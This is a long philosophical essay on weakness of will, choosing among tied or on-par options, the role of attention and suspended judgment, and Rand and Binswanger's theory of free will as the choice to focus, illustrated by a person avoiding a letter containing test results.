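Hinchman (2009), in *Receptivity and the Will*, agrees that following one's own judgment is hard but denies that it takes a faculty of willpower. He compares it to a dancer following a partner's lead. Following can take great effort if the dancer is furious with the partner, but the effort goes into staying receptive to the lead. In Hinchman's view, people who act against their judgment or abandon a resolution mistrust the self that made it. This mistrust should lead them to deliberate again. They are irrational because they neither rely on the earlier verdict nor reconsider it.

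This describes some letter-holders well, such as one who suspects that, feeling brave on Friday, they had no idea what Monday would be like. It is less convincing for someone who has no doubts about Friday's judgment and simply dreads the news. Still, Hinchman and Holton agree that the judgment was complete on Friday, and that relying on it on Monday was a further task that more weighing of reasons would not have accomplished.

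### Wallace's power to choose, and what Watson leaves of it

In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, R. Jay Wallace (2001) defends a "volitionalist" view, on which rational agents have a capacity for choice that goes beyond their desires and beliefs. People need it to act on their conclusions when their desires pull the other way, but they can also use it to choose against those conclusions. Wallace calls this a "hazardous by-product" of the power that makes rational agency possible.

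Wallace argues partly from a contrast between choice and belief. It is paradoxical to say "it's raining, but I don't believe it", because judging something true already commits a person to believing it. But "I really ought to read this letter, but I'm going to leave it until Monday" makes sense, though the speaker may be foolish. Wallace concludes that settling what would be best does not, by itself, settle what one is going to do.

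He also points to what he calls cleverness, skill in pursuing an end that one does not endorse. Someone who decides against their better judgment to buy a bottle of rum at midnight may show real intelligence in finding the one shop that is open. If they keep the plan but won't go to the shop, they are being inconsistent. Wallace argues that this inconsistency must come from the decision to buy the rum. Merely wanting rum doesn't require anyone to go and get it, since people constantly want things that they sensibly do nothing about. Nor can the requirement come from a judgment that buying rum is best, because the buyer thinks the opposite.

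Similarly, suppose the letter-holder has decided to wait until Monday and knows that their partner will open the letter unless they hide it. The letter-holder must now either hide it or drop the plan. They didn't have to do either when they only wished they could wait.

This is a good argument that deciding differs from both wanting and judging, but it doesn't show that deciding requires a power that works independently of reason. Wallace says he doesn't argue directly for that power in this paper, and refers readers to *Three Conceptions of Rational Agency* (1999). The 1999 paper also considers a rival explanation, on which people follow their judgment because they have a further desire to do what they ought. A critic could then say that the letter-holder's desire to do what they ought was weaker that evening than their desire for peace. Unlike this critic, Wallace can explain why Austin's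 second helping looks like something Austin *did* rather than the outcome of a struggle between his desires.

Wallace also admits that many apparent examples don't involve a choice against judgment. Instead, people revise their judgment under temptation, stop attending to what matters, or carry on out of "volitional inertia", as when someone keeps flipping through television channels long after seeing that nothing is on. The letter-holder who drifts off to the electricity bill is another such example. Wallace's argument requires only that people sometimes knowingly decide to do the worse thing.

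In "The Work of the Will", Gary Watson asks whether a will has anything to do in such cases. Fix's *Intellectual Isolation* quotes him describing the position under examination as "making up my mind twice". Watson is an internalist about judgment and motivation, but according to Yarnell's *Weakness of Will and Practical Irrationality*, he thinks internalists can still distinguish decisions from assessments and keep a genuine will.

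Watson objects that views like Wallace's make weakness seem grander than it is. As Hinchman reports the argument, if the will can accept or reject any verdict of reason, then going against reason always becomes "a choice among possible commitments". The person hiding the letter would be like someone choosing a way of life, with a commitment to reason as one of the options, which is a strange way to describe hiding a letter. For Watson, an intention that escapes the guidance of judgment "fails to operate as a will". The letter in the drawer would then be evidence that the person's will has broken down, not that the will has a power independent of judgment.

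Wallace can reply that the letter-holder does not seem to be malfunctioning, since they form a plan, work out the means and carry it out just as people do with plans they approve of. It is hard to see what would settle this disagreement, because both philosophers accept the same facts and differ over what the will is for. But Watson does think the will has a role when reasons fail to determine what to do.

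### Ties

An old example of tied reasons is Buridan's ass, a donkey that stands midway between two equally good piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. (It is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, though nobody has found the donkey in his writings.) People don't starve in such situations, and the argument for a separate will is that reason alone could not have made the choice for them.

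Suppose the letter-holder finally reads the results and needs a scan. The hospital offers Tuesday, Wednesday or a date three weeks away. Taking everything into account, the patient scores Tuesday at 10, Wednesday at 10 and the late date at 7. A maximizer, someone who always takes an option with the highest score, can rule out the late date. But Tuesday and Wednesday are tied, so a rule that picks one of them has to use something besides the scores, such as the order of the dates on the form.

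The patient could toss a coin. If missing the scan is worth 0, the toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, so tossing is better than doing nothing. But evaluation gives the patient no reason to let heads mean Tuesday rather than Wednesday, because both assignments are worth 10. At some point the patient has to do one thing without a reason for doing it rather than the other.

Lowering the standard doesn't settle the choice. If the patient will accept anything that scores at least 7, all three dates pass. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare make the general point that believing an option is good enough only makes it eligible, and several options may be eligible at once.

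Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection "picking" in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". People *pick* when they are indifferent between the options, can't have both, and would rather have either than neither. They *choose* when they select an option because they prefer it. A shopper might choose tomato soup over chicken and then pick one of forty identical cans. The patient chooses to have the scan this week but picks the day.

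Hieronymi thinks that picking is still an exercise of reason. A detective with equally strong evidence for and against a suspect's guilt ought to suspend judgment, but a patient with equally strong reasons for either of two days may pick either. She explains this by saying that the questions "is it true?" and "shall I do it?" have different standards. On her account, reasoning about what to do ends in an intention, not in a belief about what is best, so it can end even when no option is best. She treats weakness of will similarly. The letter-holder has answered "read it" to "what do I have most reason to do?" but "no" to "shall I read it now?".

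She also argues that a separate will would make it harder to explain responsibility. We can ask the letter-holder why they hid the letter, but it makes no sense to ask someone for their reasons when their leg muscle goes into spasm. If willing were only a mechanism that carries out judgments, or fails to, it would be more like the spasm. This is a strong objection to treating the will as such a mechanism, but a weaker one to Wallace's view that choosing is something people do, usually for reasons. Hieronymi also lets reasoning include deciding, so she accepts that judging an option best and deciding on it are different acts and denies only that they belong to different faculties.

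A tie proves that scores alone are not enough to produce an action, because something must also select an option. A coin can do this without a will, and so can a booking program that takes the first date with the top score, or the random sampling that language models use to produce text. The patient must still go along with the coin, but they would also have had to go along with a clear winner, so that step is not specific to ties.

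### Parity and commitment

Exact ties are rare outside cases such as choosing between identical items in a supermarket. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Holton thinks that when people choose without judging one option best, it is usually because they lack the time or resources to work out which is best. In *The Act of Choice* he distinguishes such choices from random picking, because choosers often draw on abilities that random picking does not involve. For example, an experienced nurse who can't say which of two patients to see first may still choose better than a coin toss would.

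Ruth Chang thinks some hard choices would remain hard even with unlimited time. Suppose the scan leads to a choice between an operation, which is frightening but soon over, and two years of drugs, which are mild but tiresome. After careful thought, the patient finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one should decide the matter, just as raising Tuesday from 10 to 10.1 would. But if the hospital offers a nicer room with the operation, that makes the operation better than it was, yet it still doesn't seem better than the drugs. So the original options were not equal.

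Chang concludes that options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. She argues separately that they are comparable. A terrible operation would clearly be worse than the drugs. Someone could improve it in small steps until it became the operation on offer, and it is hard to believe that any one of those steps would make it impossible to compare with the drugs.

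Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can do more than pick one. They can commit to an option by putting their will behind some feature of it, which gives them a new reason to take it. The patient might commit to being someone who faces a danger and gets it over with, and would then have more reason to have the operation. In her view, commitment differs from a coin toss because it changes what the patient has reason to do, both now and in later choices. A toss can select the operation, but it leaves the patient with the same reasons as before, and they would lose nothing by tossing again.

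Some critics don't accept that parity exists. John Broome explains such cases by vagueness. On his view, there is no sharp fact about which option is better. Others explain them by ignorance. Perhaps the drugs are worth 10.4 and the operation 10, but the patient can't detect differences smaller than a point. A room worth an extra 0.1 wouldn't help them choose, even though the drugs were better all along. If hard choices are like this, a commitment makes up for a gap in the patient's knowledge rather than in their reasons.

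A different objection is that people can't create reasons by deciding to have them. Bratman raised this problem, known as bootstrapping, about intentions in general. If intending to do something gave a person a reason to do it, a foolish plan could become sensible once someone adopted it. Wallace's example is a man who resolves in a spiteful mood to burn his roommate's books. The resolution doesn't make burning them any better, and Wallace thinks the man can carry it out without believing that it does. Chang can answer this example because she thinks commitments create reasons only when a person's other reasons don't settle what to do, and there are plenty of reasons not to burn the books.

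Her answer works less well against Wallace's own account of what a decision does. On that account, a patient who has decided on the operation must either take the steps it requires or give up the decision, but has no new reason to favor the operation. This demand for consistency may be enough to explain why committed people behave differently from people who have just tossed a coin.

It is also unclear why the patient commits to the operation and not to the drugs. If they have a reason, evaluation could have settled the choice, and if they have none, the commitment begins with something very like a pick. A program could also pick one of the two options scored 10 at random, raise its score to 11, store the result and stick to it in later choices. Chang would deny that this program has committed itself to anything, because in a commitment the person, and not a process inside them, gives the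 option its extra weight. To defend that answer, she needs to explain what the person does that the program doesn't.

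## Attention and suspended judgment: Descartes, Locke and James

In Chang's account, people use their will at the end of deliberation, when they have compared the options and still have to choose. René Descartes, John Locke and William James give the will an important role earlier. In their accounts, people use it on their own thoughts, by accepting an idea, stopping to examine it or keeping it in mind, and their physical actions largely depend on this. Someone trying to open a frightening letter, for example, would mainly need to control what they think about, since moving their fingers would take very little control.

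### Descartes: the will in judgment

In the Fourth Meditation of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes asks how people can make mistakes if God, who does not deceive, gave them their power of judging. He answers that judging takes two faculties. The understanding only presents ideas, and the will affirms an idea, denies it or does neither. A person who considers the idea that their test result is normal makes a mistake only if they affirm it and it is false.

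This gives the will a part in belief as well as action. Descartes, unlike Scotus, treats accepting a proof as an act of will, so the letter-holder already uses their will when they conclude that reading the letter is best, before they decide to read it.

Descartes thinks errors happen because the will reaches further than the understanding. People understand few things clearly, but they can affirm or deny things they don't understand. Suppose the letter-holder notices that the envelope is thin and concludes that the news is good. Descartes would say that they should have withheld judgment, and that they misused their freedom even if the news is good, because they were right only by chance.

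When Descartes considered whether he existed, however, the idea was so clear that he "could not but judge" that he did. He denies that anything external forced him. He thinks the idea's clarity strongly inclined his will, and that he believed it more freely as a result. He calls indifference, or having no reason to go one way rather than the other, "the lowest grade of liberty" because it comes from not knowing enough.

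Baruch Spinoza objected in his *Ethics* (1677) that accepting an idea is not a separate act, because having an idea already means affirming its content unless another idea rules it out. A child who imagined a winged horse and had nothing else in mind would take the horse to be there. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested a view like this in 1990. They showed people definitions of supposedly Hopi words, then told them whether each definition was true or false, and sometimes interrupted them right then with another task. After interruptions, people tended to remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false, as if rejecting a statement took an extra step. In 2005, however, Uri Hasson and colleagues found no such bias for statements that are informative even when false. So people can apparently understand at least some statements without first accepting them, as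 Descartes thought.

### Can a person resist a clear truth?

In a May 1644 reply to the Jesuit Denis Mesland, who had raised the subject of free will, Descartes says (*Correspondence*) that if we see very clearly that something is good for us, we cannot stop wanting it as long as we keep thinking about it. But he adds that we rarely keep our minds on one thing for more than a moment. Once our attention leaves the reasons, we remember only that the thing seemed good. We can then think of a reason to doubt that it is, and suspend judgment or even reach the opposite conclusion.

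Aquinas had also said that people can avoid willing a thing by not thinking of it. Descartes uses the point to explain wrongdoing. He says that people who do wrong need not see clearly that the act is bad when they do it. They may only remember having once judged it bad, without attending to the reasons. The letter-holder who says at bedtime "I know I ought to read it" may be reporting a verdict from that afternoon. Davidson had to say that such a person never quite drew the conclusion, whereas Descartes can say that they drew it and then stopped looking at what supported it. Descartes's account is easier to believe, and it suggests a test in which the person goes through the reasons again. If they agreed with every one and still went to bed, Descartes would have to say that they didn't see the reasons clearly enough.

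In a second letter, of February 1645, Descartes seems to go further. He writes that when an evident reason draws us one way, it is hard "morally speaking" to go the other way, but "speaking absolutely" we can. We can refuse to pursue a clear good or to accept an evident truth, provided we think it good to show our freedom by refusing. He adds that people make more use of their power to choose when they follow the worse course "while seeing the better".

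Ihara notes in *Descartes on the Two Kinds of Indifference* (2021) that some scholars conclude Descartes had changed his mind. The letter does separate two meanings of "indifference". One is having no reason to prefer either side, which Descartes still ranks lowest. The other is a positive ability to do a thing or not do it, which he says the will has even when all the reasons favor one side.

The letters can be reconciled if the thought of showing one's freedom takes attention away from the clear reasons, so that the person resists by looking elsewhere, as in 1644. But "while seeing the better" suggests that they still have the better option in view, which would bring Descartes close to Scotus. Either way, the person has a motive for refusing. Such a refusal is easy to imagine with an action, since someone might leave a letter unopened just to prove that they don't have to follow anyone's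 orders or even their own good sense. It is harder to imagine with a belief, since saying aloud that two and three make six won't make a person doubt that the answer is five.

### Locke: the power to suspend a desire

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Book II, Chapter XXI), says that asking whether the will is free is like asking whether someone's sleep is swift or their virtue square. The will is one power and freedom is another, and only a person can have either. People are free when they can do a thing or not do it, whichever they choose. Suppose someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a friend he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes up and gladly stays. Locke says he stays voluntarily but isn't free, because he couldn't leave. Locke thinks it absurd to ask whether people are also free to will what they will, because one will would have to determine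 the acts of another, and so on without end.

*Locke on the Suspension of Desire* (1998) explains that the first edition of the *Essay* allowed people freedom of action but not of will. Locke revised the chapter heavily for the second edition. He had assumed that the greater good determines the will, but he now decided that uneasiness does. By uneasiness he meant discomfort, including the discomfort of wanting something one lacks. His example is a drunkard who knows that drink is ruining his health and his finances. Between visits to the tavern he resolves to stop, but when he starts to miss his drink and his friends, he goes back. He still sees the greater good, but its absence doesn't make him uneasy enough to stay away. The letter-holder can likewise rate early treatment far above a quiet evening but feel much more dread of the letter than longing for treatment.

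Locke adds that people don't always act on whichever discomfort is worst, because they can usually suspend a desire, keeping it from moving the will while they examine whether satisfying it would really make them happy. The examination can change what they want. A person who thinks repeatedly about a distant good can become uneasy without it, so that it starts to compete with nearer goods. The letter-holder could picture treatment starting a month late until waiting felt worse than reading the letter.

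Locke calls this power to suspend a desire "the source of all liberty". By pausing, a person can bring their will under their own considered judgment, and Locke sees no loss of freedom in following that judgment. He can't place liberty between judging and willing, because he thinks people will an act as soon as they judge it best. He doesn't want to place it before any judgment either, because a person would then be choosing without knowing which act was better. He compares suspending a desire to standing still when unsure of the way. Examining the desire is like consulting a guide, and willing is like following the guide's directions. Locke also uses the pause to explain how people can be at fault even though they always will what seems best to them at the time. They can be blamed for not having stopped to check.

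An obvious objection is that people need a motive to pause. If that motive is another uneasiness, such as a fear of making a mistake, then they pause only when that fear is their most pressing uneasiness, and Locke has added nothing to his theory of motivation. If they can pause without any such cause, he has admitted an exception to it. According to Walsh's *Locke and the Power to Suspend Desire*, Locke's correspondent Philippus van Limborch thought that this power to pause introduced events without determining causes, and pressed him about it. Commentators still disagree about this objection.

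Locke does offer a motive, the constant desire for happiness, which gives everyone a reason to check whether an apparent good is a real one. But a motive that everyone has can't explain why one person stops to think and another doesn't. Locke also argues that anyone who can control a passion in front of a prince can control it alone. This is good evidence that people have the ability, but it also suggests that they use it when they have a strong enough motive, as the objector would expect.

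Locke's theory may not need uncaused pauses. Leisinger argues, against the standard interpretation, that for Locke, liberty requires the power to suspend and examine desires as well as the power to act or not act at will. On this reading, an animal that always did what it most wanted, and couldn't ask whether what it wanted was worth wanting, would lack liberty. A person would still differ from that animal even if every human pause had a cause.

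Pausing is useful only if the person then examines the desire. Someone holding a letter might say they need time to think about whether to open it. They have then suspended the desire to open it, but they can leave it suspended all evening without thinking about the question.

### James: effort of attention

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that often nothing we are aware of happens between thinking of a movement and making it. For example, a person notices dust on their sleeve during a conversation and brushes it off without deciding to. James took such "ideo-motor" actions as the model for all voluntary action. He held that the idea of a movement always tends to produce the movement, and does so unless another idea prevents it. Readers could try this by imagining crooking a finger while keeping it straight. The finger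 would tingle, he said, but stay still because they were also thinking of its not moving.

James's main example is getting out of bed in a freezing room. A person lies there for an hour, telling themselves that they must get up, but thoughts of the cold keep the thought of rising from getting them out of bed. Then they start daydreaming about the day ahead and forget the cold. They think that they can't lie there any longer, and find that they are already up. On his account, a moment without the opposing thought was enough for them to rise without an extra push.

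Sometimes the opposing thought doesn't go away. James described five ways in which people reach decisions, and four of them take little or no effort. The reasons may come to favor one side clearly. A person tired of hesitating may let some accident decide, or act on a sudden impulse. Grief or fear may make them more serious, so that one option loses its appeal. The fifth is the only kind in which they keep both options in view and choose one with what James calls a "slow dead heave of the will", aware of what they are giving up. He thought such decisions were rare. He suggested that people overestimate how common they are because, while deliberating, they often feel how hard it would be to decide *now*, and later wrongly remember having made that effort.

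When willing takes effort, the effort goes into keeping a difficult idea in mind. James's drunkard finds a new description for every drink, such as that it is a brand he ought to try, that it is Christmas, or that it will help him make a stronger resolution to give up. James expects him to stop before long if he can keep thinking of drinking as being a drunkard, and as nothing else. The letter-holder has similar descriptions, such as "waiting for a better moment", and would have to keep "hiding from the result" in mind instead. James therefore called effort of attention the essential phenomenon of will. He held that the willing is complete once the idea is stable in the mind, and that what the muscles do is a matter for physiology.

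James then qualified this. A person can give an act their whole attention and still hesitate just before it happens, because they realize that they won't be able to undo it. They then have to consent as well as attend, and James admitted that he couldn't analyze consent any further. The qualification helps his theory, because without it he could explain any failure to act by saying that the idea didn't have the person's full attention, which would be hard to test. But it also makes attention only part of willing and brings back a separate step of deciding.

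For James, the question of free will is whether the amount of effort is fixed in advance, or whether a person with the same ideas in mind could have made more. He pointed out that the feeling that they could have may be misleading, since a river that could feel might experience each eddy as its own effort to flow backward, even though the rest of the current was pushing the water that way. If someone keeps their mind on an unwelcome thought for ten seconds, nobody can tell whether they could have managed eleven. To find out, psychologists would have to measure everything that led up to the effort and prove that no other amount could have followed, which James thought they would never manage. He believed in free will for ethical reasons, which he left out of the book. He also thought that free effort, if it existed, could only hold an idea in mind slightly longer or more intensely, though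 this might be enough to settle a close decision.

### Captured and directed attention

Psychologists now distinguish attention that a stimulus captures from attention that a person directs toward a goal. A bang captures attention whether or not anyone wants to hear it, whereas a person looking for a friend in a red coat directs attention to red things. The two are hard to separate. In the early 1990s Jan Theeuwes found that people looking for an odd shape took longer if another item had an odd color, even though they knew color was irrelevant. Charles Folk and colleagues replied in 1992 that capture depends on what people are looking for. In their experiments, a colored cue in the wrong place drew attention when people were searching for a color, but not when they were searching for something that appeared suddenly. In 2021 researchers from the rival camps, including Theeuwes and Folk, wrote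 in a joint paper that their views had moved closer together, partly because of evidence that people can learn to suppress a conspicuous distraction.

Past rewards also affect what people attend to. Brian Anderson and colleagues showed in 2011 that colors that had earned people money kept distracting them after the payments stopped, even though the colors were neither especially conspicuous nor relevant to the task. The letter-holder may similarly look at the electricity bill because they are used to dealing with bills. If so, their control over their attention tonight depends partly on habits formed years ago.

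Philosophers also dispute whether directing attention is an action at all. Mele gives the example of someone who sets out to think of seven animals whose names start with "g". They can do this on purpose, but when "goat" comes to mind, they can't have been intending to think of goats in particular, since they would have had to think of goats already. Galen Strawson concludes that people do very little in thinking beyond setting their minds to a topic and waiting for something to come. This is a serious problem for anyone who believes that people choose each new thought, but less of one for James, who was concerned with holding on to a thought that has already arrived.

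Wayne Wu, in *Movements of the Mind* (2023), treats attention as part of action. At any moment a person could respond to many things in many ways, and to act they have to select something to guide their response. Wu identifies attention with this selection and thinks intentions influence it. On his account, a person who reaches for a letter doesn't need one act of will to attend to it and another to pick it up.

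Carolyn Dicey Jennings goes further in *The Attending Mind* (2020), arguing that people's ability to direct their attention is evidence of a self with causal power beyond that of its parts. A skeptic can answer that a brain process that favors current goals over distractions would look the same from outside and might feel the same from inside. This is James's problem about effort again. The experiments on capture don't solve it, because they measure how well people control their attention, not what controls it.

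Zachary Irving argues that people who are guiding their attention feel pulled back when it strays, and that people whose minds are wandering don't. On this account, someone whose attention drifts from the letter under the magazine to the bill, and who feels no pull back, has let their mind wander. But someone who returns to the bill whenever the letter comes to mind is guiding their attention away from the letter.

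### Choosing what to believe

If belief is an act of will, as Descartes held, people should be able to choose what they believe, at least when the truth isn't clear to them. Philosophers call this view doxastic voluntarism. William Alston tested it by imagining an offer of $500 million to believe that the United States is still a British colony. You would have an excellent reason to believe it, but you couldn't, much as people can't form the intention to drink Kavka's toxin. Bernard Williams argued that this inability is more than psychological. Someone who knew they could acquire beliefs at will, regardless of whether the beliefs were true, couldn't regard them as beliefs, because to believe something is to take it to be true.

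Descartes could accept Alston's example, because it involves an obvious falsehood. Carl Ginet offers a case with weaker evidence. A couple have driven fifty miles from home when one asks the other whether he locked the front door. He seems to remember doing so but isn't certain, and he decides to believe that he did. People do talk this way, but he may only have decided to keep driving and stop thinking about the door, and the belief may have come later or not at all.

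In the passage of his *Principles* reprinted as *Relations of Belief and Will*, James treats belief and will as two ways of attending to an object, which differ in their objects. He wills to get up early tomorrow, and he believes that he got up late yesterday. Keeping tomorrow's early start in mind can help make it happen, but nothing he thinks now can change when he got up yesterday. The steady attention that helps people carry out a plan can therefore lead them to deceive themselves about a fact.

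People have more control over their beliefs when they work indirectly. The letter-holder can't just decide to believe that the result is normal. But they can leave the letter closed, think about their healthy grandparents and avoid their cousin who is a nurse, and in a week they may well believe it. They will have chosen each step without choosing the belief. They may also tell themselves that they are keeping an open mind until they know more. Jane Friedman, who has written much of the recent work on suspended judgment, argues that it takes more than having no opinion, because the person must still be asking the question. By that standard, someone who has put the letter in a drawer and stopped wondering what it contains is not suspending judgment about their health.

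## Ayn Rand's theory: free will as the choice to think

Ayn Rand (1905–1982), a Russian-born American novelist, set out a philosophy she called Objectivism in *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) and in later essays. She held that people identify facts by reason but have to choose to use it, and that free will consists in this choice, which she considered the most basic one there is. Someone who puts a letter in a drawer and stops wondering about it, for example, may have chosen not to think. James also thought that willing was mostly a matter of attention, but he left open whether people could ever have made more effort than they did, while Rand was sure that they could.

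### Focus, drift and evasion

The Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes Rand's philosophy, has collected passages online in which she contrasts the mind with organs that work automatically, such as the heart, lungs and stomach. She says the senses also work automatically, in people as in animals, but a person has to start the process of forming concepts and reasoning with them, and keep it going. She describes consciousness as "a machine without a spark plug" and says that a person's own will has to be the spark plug, "the self-starter and the driver".

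The choice to start is the choice to *focus*. According to the Ayn Rand Institute's entry on the term, focusing comes before thinking, much as people focus their eyes before going through the objects on a table one by one. A person strolling down a street and looking at the sights can be in focus without solving any problem, as long as they know what they are doing and mean to do it. When asked at a lecture how focus differs from concentration, Rand answered that concentration is undivided attention to a particular thing, whereas focus is the "set" of the mind, whatever it is dealing with. The person holding the letter could stop reading to answer the phone and stay in focus throughout.

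People who don't focus may *drift*, reacting to whatever catches their attention or comes to mind. They may also *evade*, actively refusing to look at a fact. In another of the Ayn Rand Institute's selections, Rand calls evasion "not blindness, but the refusal to see" and the source of all a person's evils. The letter-holder who turns to the electricity bill because it is next in the pile has drifted. If they turn to the bill every time the letter comes to mind, they are evading, and Rand would judge them much more harshly.

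In a letter to the philosopher John Hospers (Ayn Rand Institute archive, 1961), Rand discusses a more elaborate case, in which a geologist moves the one stone that would disprove his pet theory. Hospers thought this was just cheating. Rand agreed, but she thought the geologist could go on enjoying the role of a scientist only by believing, at least for that moment, that a fact goes away if he refuses to perceive it.

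### From actions back to thinking

Harry Binswanger's bachelor's thesis at MIT, *A Refutation of Determinism* (1965), contains the most explicit argument for putting free will in thinking. Binswanger tries to find out which human choice could be free. He uses both "volition" and "free will" to mean the existence of some event in a person's consciousness that earlier factors beyond their control did not make necessary. Leonard Peikoff, in *The Primary Choice as the Choice to Focus Or Not*, similarly calls a course of thought or action free only if another course was possible in the same circumstances. Both men therefore defend a kind of free will that determinism rules out, not just the capacity to decide on an act and carry it out.

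Binswanger thinks it naive to suppose that people choose their actions directly. He works backward from actions in five steps:

1. *Actions depend on desires and beliefs.* Someone who sees a book, wants to reach for it and is able to will reach for it. If they don't, then perhaps they wanted something else more, such as to prove a point about free will.
2. *Desires depend on goals.* They want the book because they want to read, and they want to read because they want an education.
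3. *Goals depend on whether the person has thought about them.* People who never ask what their goals should be will take them from their culture, their parents or the accidents of their youth.
4. *Beliefs depend on thinking too.* A teacher can prove on the board that three times two is six, but Johnny won't understand it if he is thinking that this is the longest proof he has heard all day.
5. *So if people are free at all, they must be free to think or not to think.*

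Scotus and Wallace would reject the first step, because they think people can knowingly choose what they judge worse. Binswanger's answer resembles what Descartes wrote to Mesland. Binswanger imagines a man on a life raft who knows that drinking seawater is a bad idea. If the man makes no effort to keep this in mind, and thinks only that he wants water and there is water, he will drink. This describes many lapses well, but it fits less well with Bratman's Sam, who says while drinking that it would be best to abstain.

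The argument shows that thinking affects what people want, but it doesn't rule out that what they want also affects whether they think. A person who badly wants to know their test result has a motive to think about the letter, and one who dreads the result has a motive not to.

### Six ways of watching television

Binswanger defines thinking, following Rand's associate, the psychologist Nathaniel Branden, as purposeful mental activity that aims at knowledge of reality. An inner monologue doesn't count, since most people have one running all day. He treats thinking as part of a high level of awareness, and illustrates the levels with a man in front of a television:

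1. The man is unconscious.
2. He is falling asleep, and the program is a faint hum.
3. He is awake. He can see one man seated facing several others and can hear him talking, but makes nothing of it.
4. He follows the story. The seated man is on trial for murder, but the viewer can't tell whether he is guilty or predict how the program will end.
5. He thinks about the program and can answer those questions, but draws no conclusions beyond it.
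6. He also judges whether the program is any good. He sees that the defendant escapes punishment because he acted in self-defense, and asks what makes self-defense different from other violence.

At the sixth level the viewer is in full focus, and at the second or third he is far out of focus. The levels aren't sharply separate, and he may move up and down them during one program. Moving to a higher level takes effort, and so does staying there. Binswanger thinks people usually face the choice as a question of whether to make the effort to think, perhaps when thinking will be unpleasant, as it is for the letter-holder, or when they could let someone else do it for them.

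Focusing doesn't give people control over which thoughts occur to them. Binswanger compares the mind to a bookstore whose stock and arrangement depend on the customer's past thinking, but the customer can decide which books to open. He adds that a child who has broken a promise to return a toy can feel less guilty by thinking about something else. But the promise matters to the child, so it will keep coming to mind, and to go on avoiding it, the child will have to stop focusing altogether.

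The bookstore example partly answers the writer Sam Harris's denial of free will. The Objective Standard, an Objectivist magazine, quotes an exercise in which Harris asks people to think of any city. A few names come to mind, but others that everyone knows, such as Cairo, don't. People who then pick Tokyo over Paris can't really say why. The magazine replies that free will was never control over which thoughts arise. That is fair, but Harris could also ask why the customer opens one book and walks past another.

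### A power of reason, not a separate will

Binswanger denies that there is any special mental faculty called "the will", although the image of a spark plug makes it sound like an extra part. By free will he means only that people control some event in their consciousness. Rand refers to "the faculty of volition" in one essay, but in *The Ayn Rand Letter* (1973) she describes volition as the choice to perceive existence or to evade it, and as an attribute of the rational faculty. In *Atlas Shrugged* she calls the freedom to think or not "the only will you have". *The Objective Standard* describes reason and volition as "two sides of the same faculty", with reason enabling people to think and volition being the choice to do so.

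Scotus thought the will could reject a judgment the intellect had reached. On the account Binswanger builds from Rand's ideas, the will has no such power, because people who keep their judgment in mind will act on it. In Aquinas's terms, Rand makes the *exercise* of reason free and leaves its *specification* to the facts, at least for someone who is fully in focus. But she agrees with Scotus that a free choice starts with the person and that nothing earlier determines it. She therefore rejects a separate will but accepts the power to originate an act, which philosophers have claimed for the will.

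### What introspection can show

Binswanger admires Branden but rejects two of his arguments for free will. Branden pointed out that people with irresistible thoughts know something is wrong with them, which suggests that healthy people control what they think about. Binswanger answers that a determinist can say healthy thoughts also have causes but don't keep returning to the same subject. Branden also cited free association, in which a psychiatrist asks a patient to stop directing their thoughts. Binswanger replies that people also tell dogs to sit without taking the dogs' obedience as proof of free will.

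Binswanger objects to calling people's experience of controlling their own minds a "feeling of freedom". Someone standing in front of a Dalí painting says "I am looking at a Dalí", and would say "I am having the feeling of looking at a Dalí" only if they had reason to think the painting wasn't there. In his view, determinists likewise have to show that the control is unreal before dismissing the experience of it.

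But the viewer can see the painting, whereas nobody can see that a choice was undetermined. Binswanger himself says that a choice to focus is free only if the person might not have made it even with everything beforehand exactly the same. People can notice that they made an effort, but they can't tell from examining that one effort that nothing determined it.

In an appendix, Binswanger quotes the philosopher Brand Blanshard on why people miss the causes of their choices. Someone deciding whether to buy a typewriter thinks about the pleasure of owning it and the cost, not about what led them to want one. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist, kept a notebook of important choices that had felt completely free, and looked back after each one for things that might have influenced him. He found them so easily that he became a determinist. Binswanger accepts this as evidence against the free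 choice of actions, but not against the free choice to focus. Yet in his own example of focusing, a person sits half asleep on the edge of the bed and asks, "what have I got to do today?" That person is thinking about the day ahead, and is no more likely than the typewriter buyer to notice what caused their choice.

Ben Bayer's defense of the theory in *Why Champions of Science and Reason Need Free Will* (2019) adds to the difficulty. Bayer is answering Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which brain activity related to a wrist movement began about a third of a second before people reported deciding to move. He argues that the choices that matter came earlier, when the participants thought about whether to take part and decided to follow the instructions. He also argues that nobody could time a choice to focus to a fraction of a second, because a person in a daze isn't alert enough to record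 the moment and a person who is focusing is mainly attending to something else. This is a reasonable defense against Libet, but if people observe the choice too poorly to say when it happened, they are in a weak position to report that it had no earlier cause.

### Whether determinism would make knowledge impossible

Binswanger relies more on an argument that determinism refutes itself. Someone who correctly predicts rain by flipping a coin didn't know that it would rain. To know something, he says, a person must have a good reason to believe it and must have checked that reason. If determinism is true, factors beyond people's control cause all their beliefs, and those factors may have nothing to do with whether the beliefs are true. For example, if a deprived childhood caused a forecaster to expect rain, nobody would have reason to trust the forecast.

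A determinist could reply that reality determines people to be rational. A forecaster may expect rain because a barometer is falling, which is a good reason to expect rain. Binswanger answers that if determinism were true, the forecaster could never know that this was why they believed it. They might have been determined to think the barometer convinced them when something else did, or to "remember" checking it when they hadn't. He compares them to someone who identifies a robin by a certain feature, then learns that another kind of bird shares it. That person must find more evidence or stop claiming to know the bird is a robin. More evidence wouldn't help the forecaster, because determinism would cast the same doubt on it. Binswanger concludes that determinism is false, since people plainly do know some things and nobody can claim to know otherwise without contradiction.

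The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had criticized an argument by C. S. Lewis, similar to Binswanger's, for confusing causes with reasons. She thought a belief was rational, whatever caused it, if the person had good reasons for it and those reasons were genuinely their own. Binswanger replies with the example of someone who accepts every idea that pleases their mother. He argues that this person can't also claim to know which of the ideas they accept are true, because accepting an idea already means judging it true. He is right about this person, but their mother's pleasure has no connection with the truth of the ideas, whereas a forecaster who relies on a barometer would change their mind if it rose.

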